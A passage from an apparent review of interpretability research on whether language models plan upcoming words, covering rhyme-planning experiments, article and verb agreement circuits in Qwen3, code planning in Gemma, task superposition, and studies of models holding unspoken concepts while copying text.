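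Gemma2 9B has a similar arrangement. Maar and colleagues found two heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend to both the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line but usually affect the next token only near the end of that line. To test the heads' role, the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the two heads' outputs with those from a run steered at the break. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect on a chosen word in the second line.

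It isn't clear why these models use the break and others don't. Size alone can't explain it, because Gemma2 9B uses the break while Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 70B do not. The way models split text into tokens doesn't seem to explain it either. Qwen and Llama merge a comma and a following line break into one token, which might make the break harder to use, but Gemma-3 12B keeps them separate and still shows no effect. Qwen and Llama also responded little at the break in the example prompts that Maar and colleagues print, where the first line ends without a comma.

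### Evidence from smaller models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the tests used features from publicly available transcoders. When the prompt stopped just before the closing word, steering changed that word only if it was applied at the end of the prompt or, in one set-up, one token earlier. Steering at any line break had no effect.

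Such prompts leave the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended them at a line break and let the models write the whole next line. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the break made the line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples. This strong effect lasted for only one token, and the line typically still rhymed with the original poem, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

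This could be a fault of the features. Jacopin selected them by the words they promote, so they may be features for saying a word immediately. Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing back from a closing word that the model wrote. Jacopin therefore ran a test without features, replacing the entire activation at the break, in every layer, with the one from a poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model that rhymed often enough for this test, 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The original rhyme was about as common as before.

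The activations at the break differed between the two poems, so the break contained some information about the rhyme word. But as in the large Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme didn't depend on that information. The experiment could have detected an effect on as few as 1.4% of lines. Jacopin treats the result as a lower boundary for the Haiku finding rather than a refutation.

Nainani and Watts gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for the sound of the rhyme contributed to "habit", as did features for compulsion, which were active on phrases such as "had to grab". But features that promote the word "habit" affected the output only at the last step. "Habit" was also one of the two candidates found in Haiku at the line break, but there was no sign that the instruction-tuned model had selected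 it there.

### A stored plan and a looked-up constraint

Maar and colleagues find planning in all 23 of their models, while Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in only one of 14. Their experimental results largely agree. Changing the activation at the rhyme word changes the rhyme in nearly every model that can rhyme, but changing the activation at the line break does so in very few. The disagreement is mostly about the word "planning", which can mean either that the model looks up a constraint at the rhyme word or that it stores a plan at the line break.

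On the look-back account, the model looks up the constraint while writing the second line. Every position in that line can attend to "fright" in the cache, so the model works on the rhyme there, at one or several tokens, and doesn't have to do anything at the line break. This account fits most of the open models. Hanna and Ameisen report something similar for Qwen3 models, which often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

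In Gemma-3-27B, early layers process the rhyme word, a few heads in layers 28 and 30 copy information about it to the line break, and later positions read it there. About half of the network is still available after the copying to turn this information into words. The stored information is highly concentrated at the break, since patching the comma before it or any token after it had no comparable effect. Because patching tests one position at a time, it could still miss a copy spread thinly over several tokens.

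At the break, the model also has to predict the first word of the second line. The vector there therefore helps produce both that word and a rhyme several tokens later, which is good evidence that the model can prepare two outputs at a single position. Both outputs belong to the second line, however, so this is not an example of the model finishing one part of a text while starting the next.

Gemma-3-27B may also store less than a plan. Ma and Rui scored only whether the line took the new rhyme, and the heads copy from the rhyme word, so a copy of its sound would be enough to explain their result. The Haiku result is harder to explain this way because the features at its line break represented "rabbit" and "habit", which appear nowhere in the prompt. A model can find these words only by working out what rhymes with "grab it" and perhaps what fits a carrot. Among the rhyme experiments, this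 is the clearest evidence that a model works on a later word at a boundary, but it comes from one closed model.

Boundaries may matter less where the constraint is looser than a rhyme. Maar and colleagues also steered models at the end of questions towards answering with a different noun. This worked well when either noun could answer the question. When the question clearly pointed to one noun, steering towards the other produced it much less often than a question about that other noun would have. They suspect that in these cases the planned answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one isn't enough.

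## Whether a planned word shapes the words before it

A model may choose the last word of a line early and still write the rest of the line without regard to it. A stricter test is whether the later word changes the words before it. The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple case. If the second tool in the packing list were an axe, the answer would be "a pear, an axe", and the model would have to write "an" one pass before "axe". If it writes "an" because "axe" is already active, it is working on both words in that pass.

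This is different from pre-caching, which by Wu and colleagues' definition doesn't help predict the next token. An early representation of "axe" makes "an" easier to predict, so training on next-token errors alone could lead a model to plan in this way.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which a model's internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

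A model can meet the first condition without the second. Given "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin" at the last token, and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so "Austin" probably doesn't influence its choice of "is".

In the Texas example, one vector would serve two outputs that don't depend on each other, which is closer than backward planning to finishing one item while starting the next. Backward planning is easier to establish because the later word affects the text before it, but its two goals are parts of the same phrase.

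### The circuit behind "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both kinds in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each of their three tasks, the model has to write a short word whose form depends on the word after it. One form is rarer, so a model that always writes the common form fails on the rare cases. The table shows how often the models wrote the rarer form when it was correct (recall).

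| Task | Example prompt | Continuation | Rarer form | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | an accountant | an | None at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising to over 80% at 14B |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is 1 | is | Poor up to 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | el pulpo | la | Rises with size, but never above 60% |

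The small models could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the result when choosing between "is" and "are". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14B model and a 32B model often changed the number to fit the wrong verb instead.

To find out how a model arrives at "an", Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, as in the Haiku study, but with a separate one for each MLP. If h is the MLP's input and m its output, the transcoder computes

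z = f( W_enc · h + b_enc )

m ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

The function f replaces negative values with zero, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Each of the 163,840 entries in z is one feature. The researchers label a feature based on the texts where it is most active and the tokens it promotes.

They then build a copy of the model for one prompt, with transcoders in place of the MLPs and a correction for whatever the transcoders miss. They freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale each vector. The input to each feature is then a linear function of earlier features, so they can calculate exactly how much one feature directly adds to another. The strongest of these connections form the circuit. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the circuit can't show how a feature changes where the model attends.

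In Qwen3 14B, features for accounting are active at "is", the last word of the prompt. They activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, which in turn activate features that promote "an". The accounting features are also active on ordinary text about accounting, so they seem to represent the word itself and have no special role in planning.

### Removing and amplifying the planned word

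A circuit is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Hanna and Ameisen also intervened on the model. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and was linked to the later word. A feature was linked to the word if it promoted the word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts on which the feature was most active.

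They set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong. Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely, but both effects appeared almost only when the correct article was "an". Presumably a model can write "a" by default, without having planned the noun. So in "a pear, a hammer", the second "a" is not evidence that the model has already planned "hammer".

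As a control, the researchers did the same to randomly chosen features active at the same token. Removing them occasionally did harm, but amplifying them didn't help.

Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often write "a" by mistake. These two models had far fewer active planning features on the prompts they got wrong than on those they got right, while the 14B model had many in both cases. The mid-sized models thus already seem to connect the noun to the article, and they fail at least partly because they don't activate the noun strongly enough in time.

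Even in correct answers, only a small share of the influence on the output passes through the planning features. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest comes from features that signal the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an".

### Could the link be simpler than a plan?

The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" only because their direction resembles the output matrix's direction for "an". Together with a mechanism that promotes both articles, this would produce the right answer without any step from noun to article. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while keeping all other features at their original values, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through other features, such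 as those that promote "an".

Another test supports this. When the researchers amplified the same features in simple children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. If planning the noun directly led the models to write the article, they should have written it in the stories too.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a long word, which few people would call planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less plausible as a single expression. Features for the number 1 activate features for "is", and removing or amplifying them changes how often the model gets "is" right. This answers the objection for verbs, but the model could still treat "an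 accountant" as a single expression.

In the verb task, a model might work out that the answer is singular without having settled on a number. Maar and colleagues tested this on Gemma3 27B with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", where the answer began "Now there". They steered the model at the question mark, from the answer 3 towards the answer 1. On this question, the model then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt instead of steering, it never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb.

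The results across all test questions are less clear. Steering changed "3" to "1" in only 9% of cases. In the other direction, it changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to 3. This is what one would expect if the steering vector mostly carried the difference between singular and plural. The example with the keys is good evidence of a planned number, but it may not be typical.

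Maar and colleagues also found an effect on articles in all 23 of their models. When they steered the models from one noun to another, for example from "eye" to "heart", the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. Their study covers far more models than the Qwen3 study, but its control is weaker. Every pair combined a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the steering vector could have encoded the article as well as the noun.

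Choosing between "a" and "an" also requires planning less than a whole word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* reports that the part of the noun's representation that encodes its sound has a causal effect on this choice. The features in Qwen3 14B are more specific than an encoding of sound, since they represent accounting or the word "accountant".

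The results outside English are mixed. In the Spanish task, the researchers found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. These features responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

Tests in Chinese gave better results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "two loaves of bread", and the right measure word depends on the noun. Using ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and added those for another's. The model then switched to the other noun's measure word in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. When the features could act only directly on the output, the effect was about half as large. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so part of the effect may be simple association.

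### The approaching end of a line

An article and its noun are usually close together, so to look for planning over longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen had the smaller models complete couplets from 985 first lines that Qwen3 32B had written on 43 topics. The 14B model produced a full rhyme in about 60% of cases, or about 80% if a matching vowel was enough. For each model, the researchers then traced the circuits behind up to 100 successful rhymes.

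In one circuit, the model writes the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Partway through that line, features that normally respond two to four tokens before a line break become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the end of a line. The heads carry the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes "laid". End-of-line features then cause the model to stop.

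Several interventions support this account:

- When the researchers amplified the near-end features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- When they suppressed the near-end features throughout the second line, the same models rhymed less than 20% of the time, on couplets they had all rhymed before.
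- Suppressing the end-of-line features at the end of the first line did similar damage, because the model could no longer find the rhyme. Suppressing them at the end of the second line made the model carry on past its rhyme.
- Redirecting the five attention heads that depended most on the near-end features also reduced rhyming, though less.

Of the experiments on planned words, the one that found this circuit comes closest to showing a model finishing one unit while preparing a later word. Over the same few tokens, the activations represent both that the line is about to end and the sound it has to end on. But these are two steps of one task, because the approaching end of the line triggers the rhyme. The rhyme also belongs to the line that is ending, and nobody checked whether the activations represented the next line.

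The circuit suggests how a model could start on the next item slightly before a break without planning it far in advance. A signal that the current item is nearly finished could trigger a search of the prompt for what comes next. In Qwen3, the search goes back to the last word of the first line, which fits the patching results in *Where's the Plan?*.

### Does the rest of the line lead up to the rhyme?

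The rhyme features at the end of the first line are the best candidates for a plan, because they are active before the second line begins. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and amplified the ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the second lines then used the new rhyme. This meets the condition for forward planning, at least of a sound.

The words before the rhyme changed too, and in the larger models they diverged from the original line sooner than under ordinary random sampling. But these changes didn't necessarily make the line suit the new rhyme. To check, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the model fill it in while they steered the model towards the new rhyme. If backward planning had shaped the steered line, the model should have produced the new rhyme more often there,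 but it did so about equally often in both lines.

The evidence against backward planning is not conclusive. In the two largest models, the differences went slightly in the expected direction. Hanna and Ameisen's test may also miss a weak effect, because the steering itself supplies the new rhyme and the earlier words may add little. In Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, which leaves out the first line, the rest of the second line did favour the right rhyme. Qwen3 could have a slight preference of this kind that Hanna and Ameisen's test did not detect.

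In a small minority of couplets, the larger models also had active features for a particular closing word before they wrote it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". To test whether such features can shape earlier words in prose, the researchers amplified them three to seven times while models continued short openings from children's stories. In one story, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night".

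Hanna and Ameisen counted a continuation as a success if it contained the target word, made sense up to that word, and had earlier words adapted to fit it. They judged the last criterion by hand on a sample. The success rate rose with model size but reached only about 10% in the 14B model. Some successes are more convincing than others. "In the" can precede thousands of nouns, whereas in "had a recurring dream", another of their examples, "recurring" clearly leads up to "dream". They describe their own uncertainty as "rather high".

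### Planning and improvisation in code

Planning might be more useful to a model when it writes code, because code has many long-range dependencies. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on programming problems, using two criteria similar to Hanna and Ameisen's. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features as transcoders do, but reconstruct the activations they receive instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input.

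The first criterion, future-token encoding, requires a feature to promote a token that the model writes later. The researchers check this by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction. The second criterion, precursor influence, requires that subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that token and the later one, and removes the later one from the output. The researchers call it improvisation when a feature meets the first criterion but affects the later token only at the step just before it.

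They applied the criteria to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model could solve. They found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and could not assign either label to the other 36. They withheld a label if, for instance, the later token already appeared in the prompt or the intervention turned the output into nonsense.

In one problem, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The model writes a comma after the name of the list so that it can add the argument "key=lambda x: x[1]". A feature that promotes "1" was active before the comma, although the "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test. This would be backward planning over a longer distance than in any of the Qwen3 results.

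Another example shows that a feature can meet both criteria without being a plan. The model has to write the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6 for the nth tetrahedral number, and the researchers trace its plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" comes before the words that say what to find, and the causal mask prevents activations at "find" from depending on later words, so this feature cannot be a plan for that formula. Suppressing it may simply have disturbed the model enough to change what it wrote. Later features in the same problem could still be part of a real plan.

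The criteria are also looser than Hanna and Ameisen's because they require the words in between to change when the plan is gone, but don't require the original words to suit the planned token better than the new ones. In the Qwen3 couplets, one of these was true without the other.

Nainani and colleagues also compared the tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On the tetrahedral numbers problem, it had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create planning. This result is tentative because they tested few problems and chose only ones that the tuned model solves.

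### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clearer example from a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped the J-lens component for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" before the last word and ended the line with "light".

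The swap involved neither "coming" nor "morning", so the new closing word must have caused the change in the earlier word. The change is also natural, because "morning" suits "light" better than "coming" does. The Qwen3 couplets lacked such a change.

But this is one example, and the word that changed comes directly before the rhyme. "Morning light" is also a common phrase, so the objection about "an accountant" applies here too. The researchers made the swap at every token, so the result doesn't show that the "fight" at the start of the line caused the change. The model could have used a representation that became active just before "coming".

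### How far ahead the influence reaches

The best-controlled evidence of backward planning covers the shortest distance. In Qwen3 14B, the planned word comes directly after the word it influences, as it does with "morning light" in Sonnet 4.5. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's carrot couplet, when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the word "like" three places earlier also disappeared. The longest of these distances is eight tokens, in Gemma-2-2B's sorting program, but the criteria used there can be met by a disturbance as well as by a plan.

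All of these pairs lie within one phrase, line or expression. The planned word influences how the model completes that unit, but no pair shows a word in the next unit influencing the end of the current one. Such influence is probably rare in ordinary text, because the last word of a sentence seldom depends on the next sentence. A model could therefore prepare the next item without affecting the words before the break, just as "Austin" does not affect the "is" before it, and tests of backward planning would miss this preparation.

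These limits may also be due to the models studied. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size, but the largest model whose circuits they studied had 14 billion parameters. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, since each kind needs its own mechanism, and that ordinary training does little to encourage it. During training, the model always reads the correct text, so even if it fails to predict "an", the word is already there when it has to predict "accountant". A model that learns from its own output has to continue from a wrong "a", which might put more pressure on it to plan.

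## Running two tasks in one forward pass

A planned rhyme and the words that lead up to it belong to the same line, so a model that works on both is arguably doing one task. Other experiments test whether a model can do two separate tasks at once. Some examine several computations that all contribute to the same next token. In others, the model writes one thing while it works on something that never appears in the text. This unwritten work is closer to preparing the next item in a list, because neither helps with the token the model is about to write.

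### Two routes to one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does this, using the same kind of feature graph as for the carrot couplet. One route adds approximate sizes, for instance combining a number near 36 with a number near 57 to get about 92. Another route uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

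When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The circuit used a different method. This mismatch is probably because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but learned to do addition by predicting the answers. For the same reason, a model's own account of whether it prepares its next sentence early is poor evidence of whether it does.

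Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes an addition circuit that splits the work differently. It represents each number as a position on several circles with different periods, like the hours on a clock, and adds the numbers separately on each circle. For 6 + 8, the result is 0 on the circle with period 2 and 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. These results fit 4, 14 and 24, so the circuit needs at least one circle with a longer period to distinguish them.

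Computations can run side by side like this only if none of them depends on another's result. To solve "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", a model must compute 21 before 42, and 42 before 49. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* follows these three numbers through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5 with the J-lens. All three started to rise in the J-lens ranking about a third of the way up the network. But 21 reached first place at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used the numbers at these depths.

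In all these cases, every route helps to predict the next token, so none of them is evidence of pre-caching.

### Several answers to one query

A model can also prepare answers to different questions in the same pass. For *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that mixed examples of several tasks in random order. Some examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits, as in "11+26 → 37", and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. Each prompt had 20 examples of each kind and ended with a new query, such as "91+83 →", that didn't indicate which kind of answer to give. A model that performed only one task would give nearly all the probability to one answer.

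The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four such mixtures, with 100 prompts for each. In every mixture, each model gave more than a negligible probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. They call this task superposition and describe it with a deliberately simplified formula:

P(output | prompt) ≈ sum over all tasks of P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

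The model acts as if it estimated how likely each task is, worked out the answer to each, and mixed the answers in proportion to those estimates. The proportions did not always match the mix of tasks in the examples. Llama gave more weight to sums in digits, and Qwen gave more weight to sums in English words. When the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or write its name in uppercase, GPT-3.5 gave much more weight to the capital city.

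A model can learn to run two tasks at once even if each training prompt contains only one. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network with 86 million parameters to copy one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt contained examples of a single task, such as copying the second character. When they gave the trained network a prompt with equal numbers of examples for copying the second and the sixth character, it assigned each answer a probability of about 50%. They also proved that a transformer with seven layers and K attention heads per layer can carry out K tasks at once. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will produce them.

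These answers are alternatives for the same place in the text, like "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the carrot couplet. Once the model has written one, the others are no longer needed. The model may also need less parallel work than the results suggest, because it writes a long answer over several passes. Written out in English, the sum of 91 and 83 starts with "one", and to write that word the model only has to work out that the sum is between 100 and 199.

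### Thinking of a word while writing a sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey told them to write nothing else, so that the second task would not appear in their output. In a comparison prompt, Lindsey told them not to think about the word.

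Lindsey found the direction that represents "aquariums" by taking the activation just before a model answers "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other words. The cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at each token of the copied sentence shows how strongly the model represents "aquariums" at that token.

When the prompt told them to think about the word, all nine models represented it more strongly than unrelated words, and more strongly than when the prompt told them not to think about it. The difference appeared mostly in the second half of the layers. In Opus 4.1, the most recent of the nine, the word's representation had fallen back to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still above that level in the final layer, where it could influence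 the choice of token.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They found the effect in every model and no clear trend with size, though each family had too few models to rule one out.

A separate replication on Gemma 3 27B added a prompt that never mentions the word. Compared with this stricter baseline, telling the model to think about the word had an effect from about layer 30 of 62 onwards, while telling it not to had almost none. The researcher also used a network that describes activations in ordinary language, and had another model score from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word. The average score was 54 when the model was told to think about the word, 1 when it was told not to, and close to 0 when the prompt didn't mention the word.

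### Is the word only carried along?

The effect probably has a simple cause, since it already appears in a model with 0.3 billion parameters. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may tag the sentence's tokens for certain attention heads, which then carry the word's representation to those tokens. This mechanism may have developed to handle requests to write about a topic. On this account, the model fetches the same word at one token after another and does no work on aquariums.

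As a control, Lindsey put the word into statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between positive and negative statements was absent or much smaller than the difference between the two instructions. The effect therefore depends on more than positive wording near the word, but a tag that responds to instructions would also explain this result.

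A comparison of 25 open models gives the tag account some further support. When the prompt asked models to think about the word only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, they tended to represent it more strongly in that part, most reliably at the end. When the prompt named a layer, no model concentrated the word there. Attention selects positions, so models should find it easier to follow instructions about position than instructions about layers.

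An experiment on a related task shows that attention can carry this kind of content. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to name the thought. They then added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" at the tokens of the user's message. The model named the right word in most trials, and the vector didn't make it write "lightning" earlier in its answer. When they switched off the attention heads that best copy J-lens directions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate. Information at earlier tokens can therefore have no visible effect until it becomes relevant, and a plan for the next item would have to behave the same way.

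In the replication on Gemma 3 27B, the side task may not have been fully separate from the writing. The model represented the word in the side task most strongly at tokens such as "the", "of" and "in". After "They watched the", a model thinking about blood could grammatically write "blood" next, but it could not after "They watched the sunset". When told to think about the word, the model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 trials, usually because it worked the word into the sentence. When told not to think about it, the model failed in 4 of 2,500 trials. The analysis left out the inexact copies, but even in the exact ones, part of the signal could be a tendency to write the word, which the copying task overrides.

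This explanation works less well for punctuation. On average across 20 models in the larger comparison, the word was strongest at punctuation marks and words like "the", and weaker at nouns and verbs. A model rarely has reason to put "blood" right after a comma in the middle of a fixed sentence. The result fits the idea that boundary tokens have room for other content, although it doesn't show that models use them to prepare the next item.

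### Fruit and arithmetic during copying

The J-lens can show more than the strength of one chosen word. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They read the activations at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" was the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. In other middle layers, the readout included "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking". In the last layers, it changed to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

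They then replaced the fruit with a calculation, 3² − 2. At the same token, the readout showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, "nine" in later layers, "seven" in still later ones and, as before, "edly" in the last layers. The prompt contains neither "nine" nor "seven", so the model must have done the calculation rather than just carried a word along.

However, the model may have calculated the answer while reading the prompt rather than during the copying, with "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" above them. If attention then copied these results forward layer by layer, they would appear in the same order at "ook". The readout can't distinguish a fresh calculation from a copied result. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to block attention to the prompt's activations in the layers where the results appear.

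The evidence that models use such intermediate results is better when they have to give an answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider", which isn't in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps of this kind changed the answer as intended 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But the model had to write the answers to these questions, whereas nothing in the copied sentence depends on "nine" or "seven".

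The researchers repeated the side tasks many times on all three models, with different categories and calculations. When they didn't mention the side task, the target almost never reached the top of the readout. When they asked the model to think about it, the target reached the top in a substantial share of trials, and this share tended to rise with model size. The open-model replications showed no such trend, but they measured a word's average strength, whereas the J-lens test counts a trial as a success if the target ranks first at any token in any layer.

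Silent counting was harder. Gurnee and colleagues asked the models to count the characters in each line of a passage as they read it. At the end of a line with 40 characters, Sonnet 4.5's readout contained "forty", but also "39", "41" and "fifty". In Opus 4.5, the top-ranked numbers matched the true line width between 14% and 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded the request.

### Naming a concept is almost enough

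For the categories and calculations, the target reached the top of the readout in most trials even when Gurnee and colleagues only mentioned it in the prompt, without asking the model to do anything with it. Asking the model to concentrate on the target raised the rate only modestly, and forbidding the model to think about it left the rate about the same as a mention did. The rate fell well below that level only when the prompt said the target was irrelevant to the task.

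Much of the apparent side work is therefore priming, the effect of having recently read a word. The model has some control, since telling it that something is irrelevant makes a difference. But a target's appearance in the readout during copying is weak evidence that the model is following an instruction to think about it.

Priming also complicates tests on lists. The prompt for the packing list contains the word "tool", so if words for tools appear in the readout at "pear", the model may be choosing the second item, or "tool" may only have primed those words a few tokens earlier. "Hammer" would be better evidence of a choice than "tool", but priming can also produce specific words, as when "whale" and "ocean" appeared after a model had read "shark".

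### Two side tasks at the same time

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model two side tasks while it copied a sentence. In one version, it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals. At the token "ook", words for both appeared in a single layer, with fruits and animals alternating in the ranking. Two tokens later, at "on", neither appeared. The result at "ook" is direct evidence that a vector at one position can hold two unrelated concepts while the model predicts the next token of a sentence unrelated to both.

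To test whether the two concepts compete, the researchers looked at all tokens where one of them was among the top ten words. The other was also in the top ten in 46% of cases. The expected rate without competition was 53%, estimated from a separate prompt that contained only the second concept's instruction. The two concepts therefore hardly affected each other.

Combining a concept with a calculation gave a different result. In one example, the concept of fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer to 3² − 2 at "on". At tokens where either the concept or the answer was present, the other was also present only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. When the calculation was the only side task, its answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to hold a concept, a larger drop than the concepts showed.

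A conflict between the calculation and the concept is a more likely explanation for the separation than the measurement, although nobody has shown what they compete for. Some of the separation could still come from the measurement, because words that accompany a calculation, such as "seven", "nine", "answer" and "equals", could push fruit out of the top-ten list without removing it from the activations. But words for farm animals also take up places in the list, and they coexisted with fruit.

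If the same applies to ordinary text, how easily a model can prepare the next item depends on what the preparation involves. Keeping "some kind of tool" active at "pear" should be easy. If the model needs several steps to work out the second item of a list, such as the square root of a number that the prompt only describes, it might have to wait for a token where it has less else to do. It would then spread the work over several positions, using different tokens for different tasks.

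### What continues when the J-space changes

A model could more easily finish one sentence while preparing the next if the two tasks used different parts of its activations. Gurnee and colleagues found such a division when they gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages with various tasks. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the question's tokens. The table shows the resulting answers.

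| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language on nearly every trial, but it hardly affected the continuations or the detection of inserted sentences. The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often for all the tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that the model is using it, even when the topic is clearly relevant to the task.

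The researchers swapped the component only at the question and left the Spanish passage intact, so the model could continue the passage by attending directly to the Spanish words. It could have named the language the same way, but evidently relied on the swapped component instead. The experiment shows that the model uses different information for the two tasks. It would be a stronger test of fluent writing if the swap also covered the passage.

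A broader intervention supports the same conclusion. At each token, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions in a range of middle layers, except those for words that the model was likely to write next. Even with the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 performed nearly as well as before at judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero. It also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, and scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on these tasks. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, which it could then read back from the text.

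Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive without the J-space as automatic, and suggest that this independence could even define the term. This makes it hard to predict whether an untested task is automatic. Choosing the next item of a list might be, in which case the J-lens could miss it, or it might need the J-space, as writing a sonnet does. Tasks that require fluent writing aren't always automatic, since translation got worse without the J-space.

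Another experiment suggests why a side task needn't disturb the main one. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that it was Python. The word "python" became much more prominent in the J-lens readout. They also used a probe that distinguishes real Python from other code, after removing the part of the probe that lies in the J-space. The instruction hardly changed this probe's score, while real Python code raised it sharply. The results were similar for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The model can apparently add a thought about a text to its J-space while barely changing its underlying representation of that text.

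### What happens without an instruction

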